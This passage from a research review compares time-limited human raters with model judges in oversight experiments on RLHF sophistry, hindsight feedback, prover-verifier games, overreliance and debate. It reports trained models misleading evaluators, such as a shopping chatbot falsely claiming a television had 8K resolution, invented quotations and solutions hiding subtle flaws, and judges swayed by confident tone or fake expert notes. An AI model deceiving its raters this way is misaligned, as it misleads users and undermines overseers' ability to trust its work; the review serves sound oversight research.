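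Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because people short of time can't check a long article and a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They also argued that using a flawed reward doesn't mean intending to produce deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from raters in the earlier debate experiment, and that those raters had help the model lacked, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

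The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the model in training. Before reinforcement learning, readers with the passage and three minutes were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A rater who can't see the passage is a crude but not absurd imitation of such a reader. Hiding most of the passage from the model in training is harder to defend, because a developer would normally give it the text. The reading result is best taken as evidence about cases where the model can't find the right answer and the rater can't check it. Such cases could also occur in real tasks at the limit of a model's ability, but they aren't the usual condition of RLHF.

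The critique does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. It also applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Without a corrected training run, it is unclear how much of the 18-point rise in false positives these settings explain.

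### What a strong model judge would have reported

Wen and colleagues did not show the same answers to a strong model, but the critique gives some indication of how one might have done. As part of the check on shortened passages, GPT-4o also answered each question from the full text, getting 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions right.

Suppose a judge with this ability had replaced the human readers, based its verdicts on the passage, and been wrong 8% of the time. With the general reward model, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, so the judge would have approved about 52% of the answers before training and 50% afterwards, with a false positive rate of 8% both times. An experimenter would have correctly concluded that training had failed to improve the model, but would not have seen the human false positive rate rise from 46.7% to 70.2%.

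This estimate assumes that the judge ignores the argument. GPT-4o answered the questions without reading the trained model's argument for the wrong answer, and a persuasive argument might have changed some of its verdicts. The true false positive rate could therefore be higher than 8%, and it could rise with training. On the other hand, a judge that has the whole passage should easily detect an invented quotation.

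The reward models were model judges without the passage, and their scores rose while accuracy stayed flat. In this task, model judges therefore need the full text to avoid the weakness that lack of time causes in people. Without the text, they can also be misled, because they lack information rather than time.

### Ratings given before the consequences are known

More time doesn't help a rater when the decisive facts become available only later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses from three options. The chatbot can see a table of features and prices, but the customer has to ask the chatbot for this information.

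A model supplied the reward here as well. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, talked to two versions of the chatbot, decided what to buy and judged which service was more satisfying. In one condition it made this judgment straight after the conversation. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement.

They scored the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. With immediate ratings, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way said that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify this.

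Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each go through one shopping scenario with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants typically took about five minutes.

| Measured with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
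| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. Among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, early satisfaction had no significant correlation with real benefit. The study had no group that used an untrained chatbot, so it can't show how much of the harm to people came from training, but it does show that the timing of the feedback made a large difference.

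The hindsight method also has limits, because a customer who learns only about the purchased item may never discover what the chatbot said about the others. In one failure, a chatbot trained with hindsight described a suitable dishwasher correctly but said nothing about the alternatives, and the simulated customer bought it because there was nothing to compare it with.

In this experiment, the failure still appeared when a model took the rater's place. The simulated customer rewarded chatbots that went on to mislead people. Like the people, it couldn't see the table, so reading faster or more carefully gave it no advantage. Liang and colleagues also compared its preferences between two stores with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the human majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about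 74%. A model judge with access to the table would have caught the false claims, and training on its ratings would probably not have produced them.

### Solutions that hurried people could not follow

Raters can also struggle to judge correct answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, repeated the same problem's solution several times and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

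The control in the 2024 sophistry experiment was more encouraging, since people's confidence in their judgments of programs was better placed after the model was trained on true correctness. The mathematics result shows that rewarding correctness doesn't guarantee this improvement. It removes the incentive to mislead, but gives the model no reason to stay understandable.

Kirchner and colleagues turned the training into a game between a large model and a much smaller one to restore readability. The large model, the prover, was assigned to write either a correct solution or a wrong one that looked right. The small model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart, and after each round it was trained again on the prover's latest misleading solutions. Over the rounds, people with limited time judged the honest solutions more accurately and more quickly, though no person had taken part in the training.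 The method achieved lower accuracy than training for correctness alone.

The contractors caught a smaller share of the deceptive solutions from round to round, though the share remained fairly high. Early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones hid a single small flaw in otherwise sound work. GPT-4, which scored the solutions piece by piece, continued to give at least one piece a very low mark, so it could still find the flaw. This is the closest these experiments come to directly comparing hurried people with a strong model judge, and it suggests a weakness that only the people had. However, the human figures come from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed, and GPT-4 scored small pieces while people had 45 seconds to judge a whole solution.

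The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power made the solutions easier for people to check. One as large as the prover encouraged solutions that were accurate but hard to follow, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. Poor settings may explain both failures. If the pattern is real, the strongest model available may not be the best stand-in for a hurried person.

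### No repeat on recent models

Later work has extended the training side of these experiments much further than the human side. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), simulated users, some deliberately biased, rated an assistant's replies, and their satisfaction scores served as the reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of replies rated perfect to more than 80%. In a shopping test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing beliefs and found substantially more misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Explicit guidance on strategy and a reward that took alignment into account reduced this behaviour without making the models less persuasive.

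These studies support the idea that models learn whatever behavior a flawed training signal rewards, but they don't retest whether time-limited people accept more wrong answers after training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 sequel to the mathematics experiment, has one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The paper leaves larger studies with human evaluators to future work.

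As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 human measurements on a recent model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, from November 2026, cites the 2024 experiment as the closest earlier result. That experiment's figures describe seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, and two of its three training set-ups were missing most of the reading passage.

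Repeating the same test today would not be enough, because a current model would make too few mistakes to show whether people accept them. Even GPT-4o, now an old model, answered more than 90% of the reading questions correctly. A useful repeat would need questions that recent models still get wrong, gold labels that someone with enough time can establish, and evaluators without that time. Such questions are becoming rarer and more expensive to label as models improve, which makes it more tempting to have a model do the measuring too.

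## Experiments on trust in confident explanations

Psychologists describe two biases that can lead people to accept a system's wrong answer even when they have time to check it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from.

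Trusting an imperfect system can be reasonable. If a system is right 75% of the time and a rater can't tell which answers are wrong, the rater does best by accepting all of them, which gives an accuracy of 75% and a false positive rate of 100%. Experiments on overreliance therefore compare how people respond to right and wrong answers. An explanation has helped people judge if it makes them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but it has only made them more trusting if they accept more of both.

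*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance to control whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

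### Longer explanations raised confidence only

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from very unsure to very sure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

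The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

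In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". In their ratings, people were much surer of answers in confident wording. They were also surer of answers with longer explanations, but the extra reasons did not help them spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, with moderate statistical evidence that length made no real difference.

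Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the models. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Accepting the model's answer was often sensible, but participants were too sure of it. Paying attention to tone was also reasonable. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence better matched whether the answers were correct.

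A smaller experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had a similar result. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Questioning the model

Participants in these experiments had little opportunity to investigate. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies that gave participants more opportunity. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They made a first guess alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely and revised their estimate, spending about seven minutes per question. The researchers told them that the model was usually right and suggested ways to catch its mistakes, such as resetting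 the conversation and asking again. The researchers had arranged the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have reached 75% by accepting every direct answer. They did show some ability to notice errors. Someone who started with 50% confidence in an answer would typically have moved to 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

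Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong direct answer, and 72 of them still ended up favouring the right option. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer from what the model told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a more capable model that keeps its false claims consistent.

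Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, much like a single round of debate. They moved less towards the model's direct answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs to be replicated. The arguments did not reliably improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown the apparent reduction in overreliance.

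### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

In the second study, by Recchia and colleagues, participants had more time and could use the web. The 106 participants, all freelancers hired in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check, but these did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

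Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group, whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and decided that the answer must be correct.

This reasoning can be sound if the search had a good chance of exposing a mistake. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and their search would turn up an objection to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, finding no objection should raise their confidence to 87%, and finding one should lower it to 33%. Their average confidence in wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 55%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

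If a non-expert's search would turn up an objection to only 15% of wrong answers, finding none should raise their confidence in an answer only from 75% to 76%. People may have treated a search that found nothing as if it had been thorough.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, but misleading web pages could also explain it. The 12 wrong answers came from questions that had misled GPT-4, which was trained largely on web text, and the pages people found may have been misleading in the same way. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the opposite answer before doing the same research.

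Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as that of people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the best two outperformed all 106 main participants. This comparison gives only a hint of how seeing GPT-4's answers affected accuracy, because the group was small and not randomly assigned, and its overall accuracy doesn't show how it did on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong.

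### A second look at a hopeful result

These findings contrast with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that on factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

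People working with a model may have scored higher than either would alone simply because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the others. Together they score 80%, even though the person accepts every mistake the model makes on unfamiliar questions. The advantage shrinks as models learn the facts that people used to contribute.

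The length of the conversations doesn't prove this explanation, because difficult questions can cause both longer conversations and more errors. On the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that people had only five minutes to consult, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. The strategy would have helped little there, so something else must explain the gain.

### Model judges and hedged answers

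Model judges can recognise a confident tone. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a group of models rated how confident statements sounded, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. It is less clear that tone affects the models' verdicts in the same way it affects people's.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a test called EMBER to measure whether expressions of confidence or doubt affect model judges (*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*). They added phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" to answers without changing the content, then asked five models to compare each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the results for three of the judges on answers written by GPT-4.

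| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain / confident / hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain / confident / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 17.9% / 16.7% / 11.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.3% / 8.6% / 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 38.4% / 12.8% |

In this test, two of the three model judges marked down hedged answers, including many that were right. Confident phrases did not make the three judges noticeably more willing to accept wrong answers. Nine people judged samples of the same material and did not penalize hedging. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

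The result does not show that people resist confident wording in general, because the nine participants had the reference answer and only needed to check for a match. The people in the explanation experiments had no reference answer and relied on tone because they had little else to judge by.

EMBER also includes a test without a reference answer, in which the judge chooses between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. When both responses were plain, GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 90.3% when the right response was hedged and the wrong one confident. The same change lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3 8B from 77.0% to 52.2%.

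### When the judge already knows the answer

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a public dataset of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, and paired a hedged right answer to each with an assertive wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and two smaller models did so 92% to 93% of the time. The study included no unaltered pairs for comparison, but tone can have lowered Claude's score by at most one percentage point, since the score could not have exceeded 100%.

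The likely explanation is that Claude could answer the questions correctly on its own. A judge that can identify the true statement can ignore how either one sounds, as an expert human rater might. None of these experiments tests this directly. A researcher could ask the judge each question without any candidate answers, then compare how much tone affects its judgments on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong.

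Model judges are more easily swayed by confident wording when they assess something that has no known answer. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a model rewrite 504 conference papers in more confident and more hedged versions while trying to keep the scientific content the same. Six model reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently favoured the confident versions. The hedged versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, so the reviewers may have been penalising unusually cautious writing more than rewarding confidence. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), model judges scored confident interview answers 3.28 on average and hedged ones 2.61. Human interviewers might do the same, but neither result has a human comparison group.

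A judge that knows the answer can still be misled by some kinds of false authority. Yin and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to build pairs in which the wrong answer cited invented studies or institutions and the right answer was plain. Claude's accuracy on these pairs was only 78.8%, and the two smaller models scored 71.2% and 51.0%. This may be because a citation, unlike tone, looks like evidence, and a judge without a search tool can't check whether the study exists. Earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references sway people as well, so this is one of the better-supported examples of a weakness that people and model judges share.

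A researcher can easily remove part of that weakness by accident. Claude's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% when Yin and colleagues added a warning about this bias to its instructions. In an experiment meant to reproduce human trust, such a warning makes the judge less like the people it replaces.

Overreliance is most likely to disappear from an experiment when the model judge can answer the questions and people can't. A current model could probably answer most of the exam questions that participants in the 2024 study of explanation length could not, and a long explanation would give it little reason to accept a wrong answer. When a question is too hard for the judge as well, it may rely on the same superficial signs as people do.

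### A false verdict that overrides the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest model counterpart to the online research study. Its judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the evaluation with a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been right without it, depending on the judge and the type of task.

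In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it. In 67% to 75% of the overturned verdicts from two Claude models, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Other models classified the verdicts, so these percentages are approximate.

Both the people in the online research study and the Claude judges gave too much weight to a claim they had seen before investigating. The people became more confident in wrong answers when they had failed to find the evidence against those answers. The Claude judges often deferred to the claim despite having conclusive evidence against it, so missing knowledge doesn't explain their mistake.

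In more detailed tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes that said "definitely" had more effect than notes that said "might", and notes from a claimed expert had more effect than notes from another model judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. In four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were more easily persuaded to reject good work than to accept bad work, so for those tasks a judge primed with such notes would be a poor substitute for people who trust a system too readily.

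Brown and colleagues also tried telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts. This cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected from 30% to 12%. A single line of instructions can make the same judge much more or less deferential. No people judged the tasks with the same notes, so the experiment can't show whether the judge is closer to a human rater with or without the instruction.

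## People and model judges given the same debates and answers

Debate transcripts allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can show the same text to a person and a model judge and count how often each picks the right answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue opposing sides and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the method should favour the truth if a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

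Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is often wrong. In many versions the judge can ask questions, but nobody argues the other side. Consultancy therefore resembles ordinary rating, where a person reads an answer and its supporting argument with no opponent to point out what is missing.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 507 people and eight language models. The main finding is in the title, but the figures for people and models are more alike than the title suggests.

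### A hundred claims about unfamiliar technology

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific and technical developments, such as exoplanets, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true, and the other fitted a broader false belief. For aircraft, that belief was that nobody had built one that could reliably fly faster than sound. In one pair, the false statement was that the United States spent the 1970s on exploratory research and then gave up, which may seem plausible to someone who holds that belief. The true statement was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.

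Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each had to argue in line with the general belief behind its side. In the aircraft debate, one debater cited Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Requiring the debaters to stick to these beliefs stopped them from drifting towards the same position. It also forced the false side to deny well-documented facts, which may have made its case easier to reject than if it could choose its arguments freely.

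Participants first said which general belief they held, and the researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and in most conditions chose again. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Nobody judged more than one debate, and the instructions prohibited looking anything up.

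### How people responded

The headline result comes from 92 of the 507 people. Before the debate, 41.3% of them chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the true statement and 18 switching away from it.

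Two other groups also read a debate and gave their own verdicts before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people who later talked to each other, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 who later talked to two models. Neither rise is statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people moving to the right statement and 25 moving away from it. Debate seems to have helped people, but by about ten points rather than the sixteen in the first group.

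The advantage over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance between groups of 92 and 80. The consultancy group had also started ten points ahead. The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence of an advantage. A quarter of the people who read a debate changed their answer, mostly for the better, while more than four in ten changed it after consultancy, with no tendency towards the correct answer.

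Consultancy, in which one side argues without an opponent, also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, as longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

Carro and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

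### Model judges that already knew the answer

Model judges evaluated the same debates, first without any instruction about what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o each chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading a debate, and two Gemini models did so more than 90% of the time. The facts were probably in their training data. The table shows how many initial mistakes each judge corrected and how many right answers it gave up. These counts are reconstructed from the published percentages.

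| Judge and method | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
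| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% → 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate. But a judge that starts at 85% accuracy has far more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. If it responded to debate exactly as people did, correcting 35% of its mistakes and abandoning 11% of its right answers, its accuracy would fall to about 81%. That is between the final scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so those results don't show that the models handled the debates worse than people did.

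This calculation is limited because the few questions that a strong model gets wrong may be unusually hard or misleading, and because the counts of mistakes are small. Still, different starting points could explain much of the contrast in the paper's title.

The contrast is clearer in consultancy, where the single advocate misled both people and Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy fell significantly, and its average confidence fell from 85 to 81, while people's confidence rose by 16 points. Both therefore seem to be swayed by a lone advocate, but becoming more confident while being misled may be a weakness only people have, at least when the model judge is Claude Sonnet 4. An experimenter who relied on that model's confidence ratings would miss this weakness.

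Three small open models were less accurate with debate. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, and the declines for the other two were not significant. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable order effect when tested with beliefs supplied in its instructions.

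### False beliefs supplied by a prompt

The researchers wanted to test whether debate could correct mistaken model judges, so they needed judges that started out mistaken. They told each judge that it held a certain general belief and should answer authentically from that perspective. For the final verdict, they told it to use only this belief and the debate, not its general knowledge, and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

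| Judge | True general belief, accuracy before and after debate | False general belief, accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (their own beliefs) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

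Debate made people with false beliefs much more accurate, though they still did slightly worse than guessing. It made GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had been told to hold false beliefs, less accurate, although Claude's change could be due to chance. The other three models improved, but by much less than people did.

Claude Sonnet 4's starting accuracy, averaged over true and false beliefs, was 52%, close to the human average. But the model was nearly always right with true beliefs and nearly always wrong with false ones, while people fell between these extremes. The average alone could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking the prompt had produced a human-like judge.

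People's general beliefs are also less closely tied to their other opinions than models' are. Among people, the general belief and the choice of specific statement agreed 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with a prompted belief. People with a false general belief gave their first answer with an average confidence of 61, compared with 83 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these participants had probably never thought much about supersonic aviation policy, so they had little conviction to overcome.

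People and model judges differ more fundamentally in how the belief can change. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed may learn about Concorde from the debate. The model already has this information and is instructed to ignore it. Its verdict then depends on how it weighs the instruction to stay in character against the permission to change its mind, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may treat the two as conflicting. Some verdicts that look like stubborn belief may therefore only reflect the instruction to stay in character.

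The confidence ratings support this reading. People were more accurate when they were confident. In the debate and human discussion groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. When Claude Sonnet 4 judges prompted with false beliefs worked in panels, they were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so their confidence followed the assigned belief more than the truth.

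The researchers also tried altering the three small models' internal activity to keep it close to the activity produced by characters likely to hold true or false beliefs. On its own, this barely gave Llama and Qwen the false beliefs. It damaged Gemma's knowledge, so even Gemma judges meant to hold true beliefs became less accurate.

### Unequal differences in skill

The skill gap between debaters and judge also varied. Claude Opus 4.5 probably had a large advantage over people with no background in the subject and a smaller one over GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues chose the models by their general benchmark scores and did not vary the gap deliberately. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 study, where judges could not see the passage under discussion, debate helped both human and model judges.

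*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines more precisely when model judges benefit from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before.

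In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judges also checked less once a critic joined, and summarised its objections as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that the choice of judge can determine whether debate appears to work.

A fairer test of people against models would therefore use questions that both get right about half the time without help. Researchers could ask about events that happened after the model's training, or hide the decisive text from both kinds of judge. Neither approach requires anyone to pretend to believe something. The debaters would also need a similar advantage over both kinds of judge, which is harder to arrange.

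### Four styles of argument in detective debates

The debaters in the debates about technology argued in an ordinary way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one debater uses a style intended to exploit a weakness in judgment. They chose four weaknesses: giving early information too much weight (which they call anchoring), mistaking length for quality (verbosity), missing faulty logic (fallacy oversight) and trusting technical-sounding language (pro-jargon).

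The debates concerned four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers produced one plain debate per story and 64 altered ones, in which either the right or the wrong side used one of the styles. Each of 369 people read a single debate and named the guilty suspect, and those who answered correctly received a 50-cent bonus.

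The styles shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used a style and how often they chose it when its opponent did. The honest side could gain from the same styles, so the shift was not specifically towards falsehood. However, it weakens the link between winning and being right, which debate needs for its verdicts to work as a training reward.

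The separate estimates were 7.1 points for fallacy oversight, 7.2 for pro-jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that these styles work as a group, but it can't show which ones work.

People who correctly identified the altered side after giving their verdict had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have protected them. But rejecting a debater's case may also have made people more likely to call it biased, and the cause is unclear because they were asked only after the verdict.

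Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order never changed within a story. The right side went first in two stories and second in two others. The gap may reflect an order effect like the one in the small open models, or the second pair of stories may have been harder.

### Debates chosen for their effect on models

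Before any person read an altered debate, six models judged both it and the plain version. The researchers kept the altered debate only if at least one model's judgment shifted towards the side using the style and none shifted away. Otherwise they generated a new version and repeated the test.

This screening prevents the study from finding a human-only weakness. If a kind of argument swayed many people but none of the six models, every debate that relied on it would fail the screening, and no participant would see them. The final set contains only debates that appeared to work on some model, so the result is evidence about weaknesses that people may share with models.

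Even that evidence is limited. The screening required only one of six models to be susceptible, and a model can change its verdict between two debates for reasons unrelated to style. Repeating the process until a verdict changes will sometimes select those cases. The study also can't show whether people are more or less susceptible than models, because the screening fixed the models' response in advance. A direct comparison would give people and models the full, unscreened set of debates.

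### Other comparisons of human and model verdicts

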